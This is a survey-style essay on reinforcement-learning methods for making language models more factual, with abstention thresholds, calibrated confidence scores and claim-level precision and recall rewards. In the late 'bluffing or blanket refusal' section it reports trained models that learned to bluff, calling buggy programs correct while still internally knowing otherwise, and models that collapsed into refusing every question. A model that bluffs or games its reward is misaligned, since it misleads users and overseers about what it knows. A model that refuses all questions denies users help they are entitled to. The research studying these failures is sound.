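Some of the LongWiki figures need caution. Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each answer and then average it, so the average can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall. Three of the trained 14B models have a reported LongWiki F1 above that midpoint, including KLCF in the table above and the base model trained with FActScore alone. KLCF's F1 is 0.651, but the midpoint is 0.630. In each case, at least one of the precision, recall and F1 figures must be wrong, or the averages must cover different sets of answers.

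Training from the base model gave KLCF a higher F1 on LongFact (0.733) but lower precision. Li and colleagues attribute the higher F1 to avoiding the loss of knowledge that occurs when a model learns to imitate another model's answers. The pattern of gains was similar for 7B and 32B base models. On LongFact, F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.693 for the 7B model and from 0.575 to 0.760 for the 32B model.

A base model is a weak point of comparison, however. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 61.1% on FActScore without any KLCF training, almost the same as the 61.2% that KLCF achieved from the base model. On LongFact, its precision was higher than that of the KLCF-trained base model (0.788 against 0.704), but its recall was much lower (0.412 against 0.776). When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the instruction-tuned model, recall rose to 0.686 and precision to 0.808,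 so the training added many true claims while making the answers slightly more accurate.

The paper's example is a question about the lawyer Amal Clooney. The instruction-tuned model gave her birthday as 18 April and said she studied law at Columbia. After KLCF training, it correctly gave 3 February and New York University. The training had not supplied these facts in a reference text, so the model probably already had them in its weights. The new answer was also much longer, partly because it added safe general statements, such as that she speaks at international conferences.

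### Rewarding every supported claim

A checklist protects only the facts that someone has put on it. The detail term in the reward that Chen and colleagues use, λ log(1 + *F*), gives credit for any supported claim. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of precision, detail and relevance (whether a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer). These are averages over six tests:

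| Reward | λ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

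With the detail term added, the precision reward improved precision and raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, but the answers became less useful and their win rate fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to facts that have little to do with the question. A policy that can't lower its error rate by saying less can still lower it by adding correct but irrelevant claims.

With the relevance term in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported and 6 unsupported claims per answer. Of the added claims, 71% were supported, compared with 73% of the claims made at λ = 0. The detail term therefore led the model to make many more claims at almost the same accuracy, but the win rate fell from 54.4% to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues consider λ = 0.01 a reasonable alternative to 0 for users who want more detail.

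Other groups have had less success with comparisons of whole answers. In their shorter replication, Amatya and colleagues trained once with the relevance term and once without, and found no measurable benefit from it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gave credit when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. The paper suggests that the judge may have kept preferring the new, shorter answers because the original model's contained so many fabrications.

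Another option is to reward F1 itself. FactAlign, a method by Huang and Chen, treats an answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 190 LongFact questions, it made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model it was trained from. They did not reproduce the improvement in their own training runs with the method.

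All these rewards count supported claims by checking evidence. If a confidence judge replaced that check, *F* would be the sum of the judge's scores, so the detail term would depend on good calibration, as a fixed penalty per claim does. KLCF's recall reward doesn't use the judge.

### Rewarding coverage of a rubric

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards answers for covering a rubric, a list of up to 25 points specific to the question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, using a reference text where there is one, and a third model merges the two lists. An answer gets up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for covering optional ones.

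The researchers combined this coverage score with a grounding score *G*, which is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 if even one does not. Their preferred reward is

0.5 × *G* + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

Because the terms add up, an answer with one bad sentence still earns credit for what it covers.

They trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and several others. One of them, a version of Chen and colleagues' reward, replaced precision with *G*. The first three columns show the LongFact results, averaged over two judges. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes errors are independent and every answer contains the average number of factual sentences.

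| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Implied share of sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17% | 25% | 23 | 93% |
| Grounding only | 33% | 27% | 20 | 95% |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 25% | 30% | 28 | 95% |
| Grounding and rubric | 19% | 32% | 31 | 95% |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 22% | 33% | 33 | 95% |
| Rubric only | 10% | 39% | 47 | 95% |

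Wang and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which rewards for coverage weaken grounding. Their measure exaggerates the tradeoff, because a longer answer has more chances to contain at least one unsupported sentence. If 95% of sentences have support, about 36% of 20-sentence answers will be fully supported, but only about 9% of 47-sentence answers will be. By the rough estimate, the sentences added under the rubric rewards were about as accurate as the others. A reader who needs an answer with no errors would still be better off with the shorter one.

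The same calculation makes the grounding reward look less effective on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The reward doubled the share of fully supported answers on LongFact, from 22% to 44%, but the answers shrank from about 26 factual sentences to 15. The implied share of supported sentences stayed at about 94% or 95%, so shorter answers could account for nearly all of the improvement. In early runs, answers became so short within a few training steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

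The overall averages are harder to interpret than the LongFact results. On biographies written from memory, the untrained Qwen3-4B covered 39% of the rubric, but every trained version covered only 4% or 5%, including the one trained only for coverage. The drop seems more likely to come from a difference in measurement than from five rewards all causing the same collapse.

Rewarding only rubric coverage can fail in the same way as KLCF's checklist without the judge. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with coverage as the only reward. The answers became longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's only 10.6% of the time. They then added precision, defined as the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for the rubric, and combined it with coverage in a weighted F1 score. The win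 rate rose to 68.0% with similar coverage. But this reward penalizes true facts outside the list more than KLCF's does, because an unnecessary true sentence lowers precision as much as a false one.

A rubric can also reward guessing, because it lists what a good answer should contain whether or not the policy knows it. A rubric for a biography of Kalai might include the date of birth, which would reward the policy for attempting a date it can only guess. KLCF's checklist comes from the base model's own answers, so the recall reward mostly rewards facts the policy can recall, though the list is shorter.

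## Paying a model to say "I don't know" on short questions

In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest. If someone asks only for Adam Kalai's birthday, the whole answer is one claim, so leaving it out means saying "I don't know". Developers can give that response its own reward.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns *r*, a wrong one earns *w*, and "I don't know" earns *a*, which lies between the two. If the policy has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

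*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

This is more than *a* when

*q* > (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method from Meta and two American universities, uses rewards of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, so its threshold is 1/2. KnowRL, another reinforcement learning method, uses +2, +1 and −1, so its threshold is 2/3. A policy with a 60% chance of being right should answer under TruthRL's rewards but abstain under KnowRL's. If abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and a policy with any chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues criticize most tests for scoring answers this way.

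The threshold is also the reward for abstaining when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Adding the same constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect under GRPO. KnowRL's rewards are therefore equivalent to 1 for a right answer, 2/3 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and the threshold is the only meaningful choice a developer makes in setting them.

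GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also distort the threshold. In a group of two where one answer abstains, the other gets an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever the reward values, and the abstention gets the opposite. Answering therefore gains on average only if the policy is right more than half the time, even if the developer intended a threshold of 2/3. In larger groups, which more often contain all three outcomes, the effective threshold moves towards the intended one.

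### TruthRL and learning from outcomes

The policy isn't given *q*, so in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) it has to learn from thousands of rewarded attempts which kinds of question it tends to get right. The reward requires gold answers, which a verifier compares with the policy's answers. The reward contains no confidence score, so any self-assessment the policy learns is implicit in its decision whether to answer.

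The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also used a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Under that reward, a group containing one wrong answer and one abstention teaches the model nothing, because both earn −1. Whenever a group contains a right answer, the abstentions in it lose out. Abstaining can therefore never gain, and it soon disappears. The three-way reward favors abstention in groups with no right answer. These are the averages over the four test sets when the models answered from memory:

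| Model | Reward in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

With the three-way reward, Llama gave 33 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than it did before training, and only one fewer right answer. But training with the binary reward increased the number of right answers. Compared with the binary-reward version, the three-way version gave about six fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. For Qwen, the differences were ten and 58, and most developers would accept either tradeoff.

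The boundary the models learned between answering and saying "I don't know" did not transfer perfectly. Training included no questions from MuSiQue, which each combine several facts. When Llama chose to answer these questions, it was right only 34% of the time, although the reward makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

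| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per hundred questions. About 63% of the removed answers were right, which is in the range the rule predicts. Raising it from 25% to 50% was a much better trade-off, because only about 13% of the removed answers were right.

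Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, which they measure as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize that same quantity. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the reward of +0.5 would be best.

They also tried estimating in advance which questions the model could answer. The model answered each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they labelled the question as outside its knowledge, and during training they gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it and −1 for any other response. Adding these labels to the binary reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, again with retrieved documents, and lowered correct answers by about two points. Adding them to the three-way reward left wrong answers at about 19% and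 reduced correct ones from 44.4% to 42.1%.

The paper's explanation is that fixed labels go out of date as the model learns. The way GRPO computes advantages supports this. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the three-way reward already gives abstaining the same advantage that the labels would. The labels make a difference only when the model correctly answers a question labeled unknown, and then they penalize the correct answer.

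### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

A developer without gold answers could base the reward on the model's agreement with itself, as FactTune-MC does for long answers. An and Xu (2025) describe one such method, FiSCoRe, in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A smaller language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer in a group of five or more earns a reward of 1 if the model marked it "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns 1 if marked "unsure". At test time, "unsure" counts as abstaining.

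If six of ten answers gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, the confidence reward would favor marking all six "sure", even though the date is wrong. On the Volvo B58 question, the reward would train Gemma to mark "BMW" as "sure" and "Volvo" as "unsure". A policy could earn the full confidence reward by always giving the same wrong answer and marking it "sure".

To prevent this, An and Xu add a reward for matching the gold answer. FiSCoRe therefore needs outside labels for training, though not for computing confidence, so its results can't show how well agreement would work alone.

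They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and its share of correct answers rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, correct answers fell from 37.1% to 21.7%. The paper's other scores imply that wrong answers fell from 62.9% to at most about 23%. The model therefore gave about two-fifths fewer right answers and nearly two-thirds fewer wrong ones. On TriviaQA, which has easier general-knowledge questions, correct answers fell much less, from 68.4% to 61.7%. This fits the earlier finding that agreement is higher for facts a model recalls more easily.

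### Rewards that follow the estimated boundary

Several methods keep the gold answers but vary the reward for abstaining by question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the model can answer a question from the group of answers GRPO already samples. If at least one is right, they treat the question as within the model's knowledge, so right answers earn +1 and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Unlike labels prepared in advance, this estimate changes as the model is trained.

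The rule sets a lower threshold than TruthRL's. Suppose a policy gets a question right 20% of the time, and seven of the eight samples in a group attempt an answer. The chance that all seven are wrong is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so abstaining in the eighth sample would earn +1 about as often as answering would. The threshold is therefore about 20% before GRPO's normalization. It rises towards 50% as more of the other samples abstain, because fewer of them can be right.

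KARL also has two stages of training. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all questions use the adaptive reward. Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
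| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL's fixed rewards | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Adaptive reward from the start | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

KARL reduced wrong answers by 39 points and increased correct ones by four. Most of its advantage over TruthRL's fixed rewards seems to come from the first stage, because using the adaptive reward from the start gave results close to those of the fixed rewards. Full KARL gave about eight more right answers and five more wrong ones per hundred questions than the fixed rewards did, so about 60% of the additional answers were right.

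With Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed rewards cut correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%. Wei and colleagues trained their own Qwen model on CRAG, and its correct answers on the same test fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%. The same three rewards seem able to produce different amounts of caution, depending on the training questions and settings. KARL raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers to 26.3% and cut its wrong ones from 44.5% to 24.2%.

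AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, designed for models that search Wikipedia over several steps, estimates the success rate *p* on each question before this training begins. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns

1 − *p*^γ

The exponent γ, which the paper calls the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question with a success rate of 30% and γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.70, while answering earns 0.30 on average. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, less than the average for answering. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the break-even success rate from 50% to about 25%. A further term lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it when the model abstains too little.

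When abstaining earned nothing, a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already learned to search answered 55.2% of questions correctly and about 44% incorrectly. An adaptive abstention reward with γ = 0.2 reduced incorrect answers to about 28% and correct answers to 52.9%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 led to almost the same share of incorrect answers as the adaptive reward, but only 48.8% correct answers.

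### Adding the model's confidence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, bring the model's own confidence back into the reward, alongside gold answers. If *c* is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − *c*)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × *c*²

A wrong answer receives a reward of −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.13 at 0.5. The reward is still −1 at a confidence of 0, so the policy can't avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence.

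The reward for abstaining ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, depending on the other answers in the group. The method first treats every success rate as equally likely, then uses the right and wrong answers to estimate the chance that the true rate is below 50%. With one right answer and four wrong ones, that chance is 89% and the reward is +0.39, while with four right and one wrong, the reward is −0.39. This avoids a weakness in KARL's rule, which counts a question as known after one lucky guess.

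CalibraRL's models answered questions using retrieved passages. Judging by the scores for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 19.4% under TruthRL's rewards to 12.1% under CalibraRL, but correct answers fell about as much, from 33.7% to 26.5%. A higher fixed threshold might have had much the same effect. The results were better for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three tests, its wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 19.2% and its correct ones rose from 38.3% to 40.0%.

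The confidence term accounted for little of this. Removing it from the Llama model raised wrong answers on Natural Questions by only 1.4 points and correct answers by 0.9. This fits the weak results for token probabilities on factual claims.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model assess itself in words. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short judgment of whether the draft is reliable, and then answers or abstains. It earns a reward when that judgment is right. For the decision to abstain, the method uses a group rule like KARL's, with 16 samples.

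On MATH, a set of competition problems, REIN's version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.9% of problems correctly and 32.6% incorrectly. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version answered 49.8% correctly and 50.2% incorrectly. All four of REIN's tests cover mathematics or everyday and scientific reasoning. Rereading an argument can reveal a slip in such reasoning, but is less likely to reveal that a birthday is invented.

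### Setting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed threshold suits only one kind of use. Someone looking for ideas may want an answer with a 20% chance of being right, while a doctor may want at least 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a target *t* in the prompt. During training, the target varies from question to question, and the rewards are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. Substituting these into the formula gives a threshold of *t*.

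An earlier attempt with the same rewards failed because the model behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards, and in those groups the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. Their method, RLEC, therefore subtracts the group average but doesn't divide. Without the division, questions with high targets can dominate training, since a wrong answer at a target of 0.9 loses 9 points. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b* and gradually raises *b* from 0 to 1. By the end, a right answer at a target of 0.9 receives 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, with the threshold unchanged.

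Across eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Per hundred questions, it gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. On grade-school mathematics, the model met every target. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard-to-recall facts, it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell short of the targets, which averaged 45%, by an average of 38 points. A model that recognized what it didn't know would have declined to answer almost all of these questions. The 30-billion-parameter version did little better, falling short by an average of 37 points.

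### When training ends in bluffing or blanket refusal

The threshold rule assumes that the policy can tell questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. If it can't, the best it can do is compare its overall success rate with the threshold and treat every question alike. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, provide an example. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for abstaining:

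| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct (%) | Granite 2B: abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: correct (%) | Qwen3 4B: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

Before training, IBM's Granite model was right about 45% of the time. It went from nearly always answering to nearly always refusing as the threshold passed that figure. Qwen, which started at about 65%, gradually became more cautious and kept most of its right answers. The test had only about 100 questions, but Granite's change is far too large to be due to chance.

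Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, turn this comparison into a prediction. Their rewards offer a choice between a sure payment *b* and an attempt that earns *r* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If a share *p* of the model's attempts succeed before training, attempting pays more on average when

*r* / *b* > 1 / *p*

When "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward, training pushes the model towards giving that response to every question if the reward for a correct answer is less than 1/*p* times as large, where *p* is the model's success rate over all questions. The abstention threshold has the same form, but uses the model's chance of being right on a single question.

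They tested it on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was right 70% of the time. When the rewards set the threshold at about 90%, the model ended up refusing to answer in both training runs. At about 75%, it kept answering in the single run they tried, although the rule predicts that it would also refuse.

The researchers attribute such exceptions to two effects of training below the predicted ratio. Attempts become rarer, but they also become more successful. If the success rate passes *b*/*r* before attempts die out, the model recovers. On a logic task where *p* was 77%, all four runs at a ratio 5% below 1/*p* recovered, and their success rates reached about 86%. Four matching runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward. Training therefore didn't favor correct answers, and all four runs collapsed.

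If the guaranteed reward *b* goes to a claim that nobody checks, the model learns to bluff. One task asked a 3-billion-parameter coding model whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned *b*, while "buggy" earned *r* only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. Before training, 73.5% of the model's bug reports were valid, so reporting a bug had the higher expected reward only when *r*/*b* was above 1/*p*, or 1.36. With *r*/*b* at 1.29, training reduced the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy from 66% to 0%. At 2.72, the share after training was 74%. At 4.08 it was 93%, but the high reward for bug reports also caused false alarms, and the model accepted only 45% of the correct programs, down from 80%.

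A collapsed model may still contain the information it has stopped reporting. On the logic task, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning and used the same probe afterward. In the models that had learned to bluff, the probe still separated true cases from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

The early training steps matter most, partly because the model doesn't yet learn about each question separately. On the logic task, an early update on one item moved the model's verdicts on all the others by almost as much. If the same holds for "I don't know", rewarding abstention on a few hard questions will at first make the model abstain on easy ones too. Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap" that begins when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so that abstaining earns the higher reward. With small batches,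 the model trained on TruthRL's rewards soon refused every question. All the answers in each group then earned the same reward, so further training could not reverse this.

Even a tiny reward for abstaining can have this effect, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it count as much as a large one in those groups. In the AWA-RL experiments, a search model with no prior training in searching refused 99.9% of questions when trained with a fixed abstention reward of 0.05, but answered 49% correctly when that reward was 0.

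Bottman and Oblomkov recommend rewarding attempts generously at first, then reducing that reward once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, training that rewarded only verified answers raised the success rate from 66% to 77%, which lowered 1/*p* from 1.52 to 1.30. They then set the ratio to 1.39. In all three runs, the model that had this earlier training kept giving the honest verdict in at least 67% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%.

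KARL's first stage does something similar for factual questions, but it has to leave some abstentions for the second stage to reward. When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and never started again. The same thing happened with Granite on mathematics problems. It abstained on 0.03% of them before training and on none after training with an abstention reward of −0.25.

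## Marking or softening doubtful claims instead of dropping them

In a long answer, a model can do more with a doubtful claim than state it or leave it out. Suppose the policy is writing about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and has settled on 1953 as the birth year. As in the earlier example, 14 of 20 sampled answers say 1955, which is right, and the other six say 1953. A developer could aim for any of these results:

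| Treatment | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Omission | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. |
| Confidence score | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in 1953 (confidence 3 out of 10). |
| Less detail | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in the 1950s. |
| Date kept in the reasoning | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. (The reasoning mentions 1953 and labels it unreliable.) |

Omitting the date loses useful information, because all 20 answers agree on the decade. A confidence score or a vaguer date gives the reader some of that information. If the date appears only in the reasoning, the reader learns no more than from omission, but training doesn't need to discourage the model from recalling the date.

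### A score after each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B to end every sentence with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be correct. During training, another language model rates each sentence's accuracy on the same scale, using search results about the subject. The LoVeC method rewards scores that match these ratings.

Let *c* be the policy's score and *f* the fact-check rating, both divided by 10. The confidence reward is the average over all sentences of

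λ × [1 + (*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)) / *R*max]

In the paper's code, λ is 10 and *R*max is about 6.9. The code also keeps *c* very slightly away from 0 and 1, so that the logarithms stay finite. A single sentence then earns:

| Score given | If the sentence is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| 9 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
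| 0 | −10.0 | 10.0 |

The policy's average reward is highest when its score equals the sentence's chance of being true. Nearly all of the penalty applies to complete certainty, so a 10 is a better choice than a 9 only if the policy is about 99% sure.

The code then raises these values to the power 1.5 and adds a small bonus for accuracy. A false sentence scored 0 ends up with 31.6 and a true sentence scored 10 with 33.1, so a policy that flags its fabrications gains very little reward by removing them. This fits the results, in which the average accuracy rating of Llama's sentences was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and the answers stayed about the same length.

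Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with DPO. Each pair contains the same answer twice, once with the fact-check ratings as its scores and once with random wrong scores. To compare methods fairly, they had each one score the same biographies by Llama:

| Method | Calibration error (points) | Rank correlation with the fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a score, without training | 25.3 | 0.11 |
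| Fine-tuned P(True) | 21.7 | 0.40 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 29.5 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 25.8 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 7.3 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the calibration of the model's confidence scores, but the scores rank sentences only slightly better than sampling agreement does. Their practical advantage is speed, because the model writes them along with the answer, which took about a twentieth of the time that sampling did.

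Averaging the scores over each biography raised the GRPO version's correlation from 0.65 to 0.77. The scores are apparently more reliable for judging whole biographies than individual sentences.

Two of the paper's examples illustrate this. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, the DPO model gave a 2 to the false statement that doctors treat it with antibiotics. In an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, it gave an 8 to the false statement that the ruling had a panel of scientific advisers evaluate expert evidence. The answer's last sentence correctly assigns that role to the trial judge.

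A reader may also misunderstand a middle score. The model's instructions define the score as its certainty that the sentence is correct, but the fact-checker gives a 4, 5 or 6 to sentences that mix accurate and inaccurate information. A 5 could therefore mean that the whole sentence has an even chance of being true, or that it gives the right profession but the wrong birth year. And if someone copies a false sentence without its score, the people who read the copy get no warning.

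LoVeC needs outside evidence for training, even when no stronger model does the checking. In the GRPO version, a frozen copy of the policy's starting model compares the sentences with the search results. In the DPO version, replacing GPT-4o with Llama-3-8B as the checker raised the calibration error from 5.0 to 9.8 points on the main test and lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.58. Llama still received the search results, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn these scores from its own knowledge.

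### Scoring claims before writing the answer

Scoring each atomic claim separately avoids the problem of mixed sentences. Liu and Wang's reward, which applies a fixed penalty per claim, is part of a larger method called CURE. The model first reasons about the question, noting its confidence in each fact, and then lists its claims with a confidence score from 0 to 1. A filter keeps the claims scored 0.8 or higher, and the model writes its answer from those, with the score beside each one. A user who wants fewer errors can raise the cutoff without retraining the model.

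One worked example in the training prompt concerns the Haymarket riot of 1886 in Chicago. Its list includes the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, scored 0.4, and the vaguer claim that they killed several, scored 0.95. The filter would drop the exact number and keep the vaguer claim, so CURE can soften a detail if the model lists both versions.

Training has four steps:

1. The model imitates about 3,000 examples in the required format. A web-search checker verifies the claims, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model corrects the scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
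2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that address the question, can be checked on their own and match the preceding reasoning.
3. The model writes four answers to each prompt. The larger Llama model takes the one with the worst scores and corrects them without changing the claims. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
4. GRPO applies the fixed-price reward. It updates only the wording of the claims and leaves the confidence scores alone, because rewarding accuracy and calibration together had pushed about 95% of the scores above 0.9.

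On biographies, the third step brought by far the largest gain, raising the share of supported claims from 49.2% to 64.7%. Its training pairs differ only in their confidence reasoning and scores, so most of the gain probably comes from the filter having better scores to work with. The paper's headline improvement of 39.9% on biographies is a relative increase, from the 47.1% that Chen and colleagues reported for their reward to CURE's 65.9%, a difference of 19 points.

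The effect on recall is less clear. Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, a separate benchmark with a list of reference claims for each question, and report it only as a curve against average precision on the other three tests. On that curve, CURE achieves better combinations of precision and recall than either the untrained model or Chen and colleagues' method. Liu and Wang describe its recall as competitive with the untrained model's. But they measured precision and recall on different questions, so readers can't tell from the curve how many true claims the filter removed from the biographies.

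CURE probably removed quite a few true claims. Its scores have an AUROC of about 0.67 on all three precision tests, so a false claim scores higher than a true one in roughly one pair out of three. On biographies, the untrained model's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.69. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 80.4% precision on FactBench after the same training but only 24.6% on biographies.

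### Keeping doubtful steps in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In its method, Calibration-Aware Generation, the model reasons as usual but labels each step reliable or unreliable, then builds the answer from the reliable steps. The model could label the 1953 date unreliable in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer.

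To prepare the training examples, the researchers collected a model's reasoning and answers for 5,000 everyday questions. They split each reasoning step into atomic claims and checked them by web search. They counted a step as reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a threshold, and thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to rely only on the reliable steps, softening or removing everything else. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 68% to 80%. GPT-5 also checked the rewritten answers and found that 96% added nothing new.

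The model learns to imitate both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. In a second stage, for smaller models, the student writes its own reasoning and answers, and a larger model trained in the same way corrects the student's probabilities token by token. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B over five tests:

| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
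| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| First stage | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Both stages | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

Abstention training teaches the model to refuse whole questions, which works poorly for long answers. A refusal gets an F1 of zero because it contains no supported claims. It apparently gets zero precision too, so the 32.5% precision doesn't mean that the model fabricated more. Chen and colleagues' reward, which checks claims by web search, left the averages almost unchanged.

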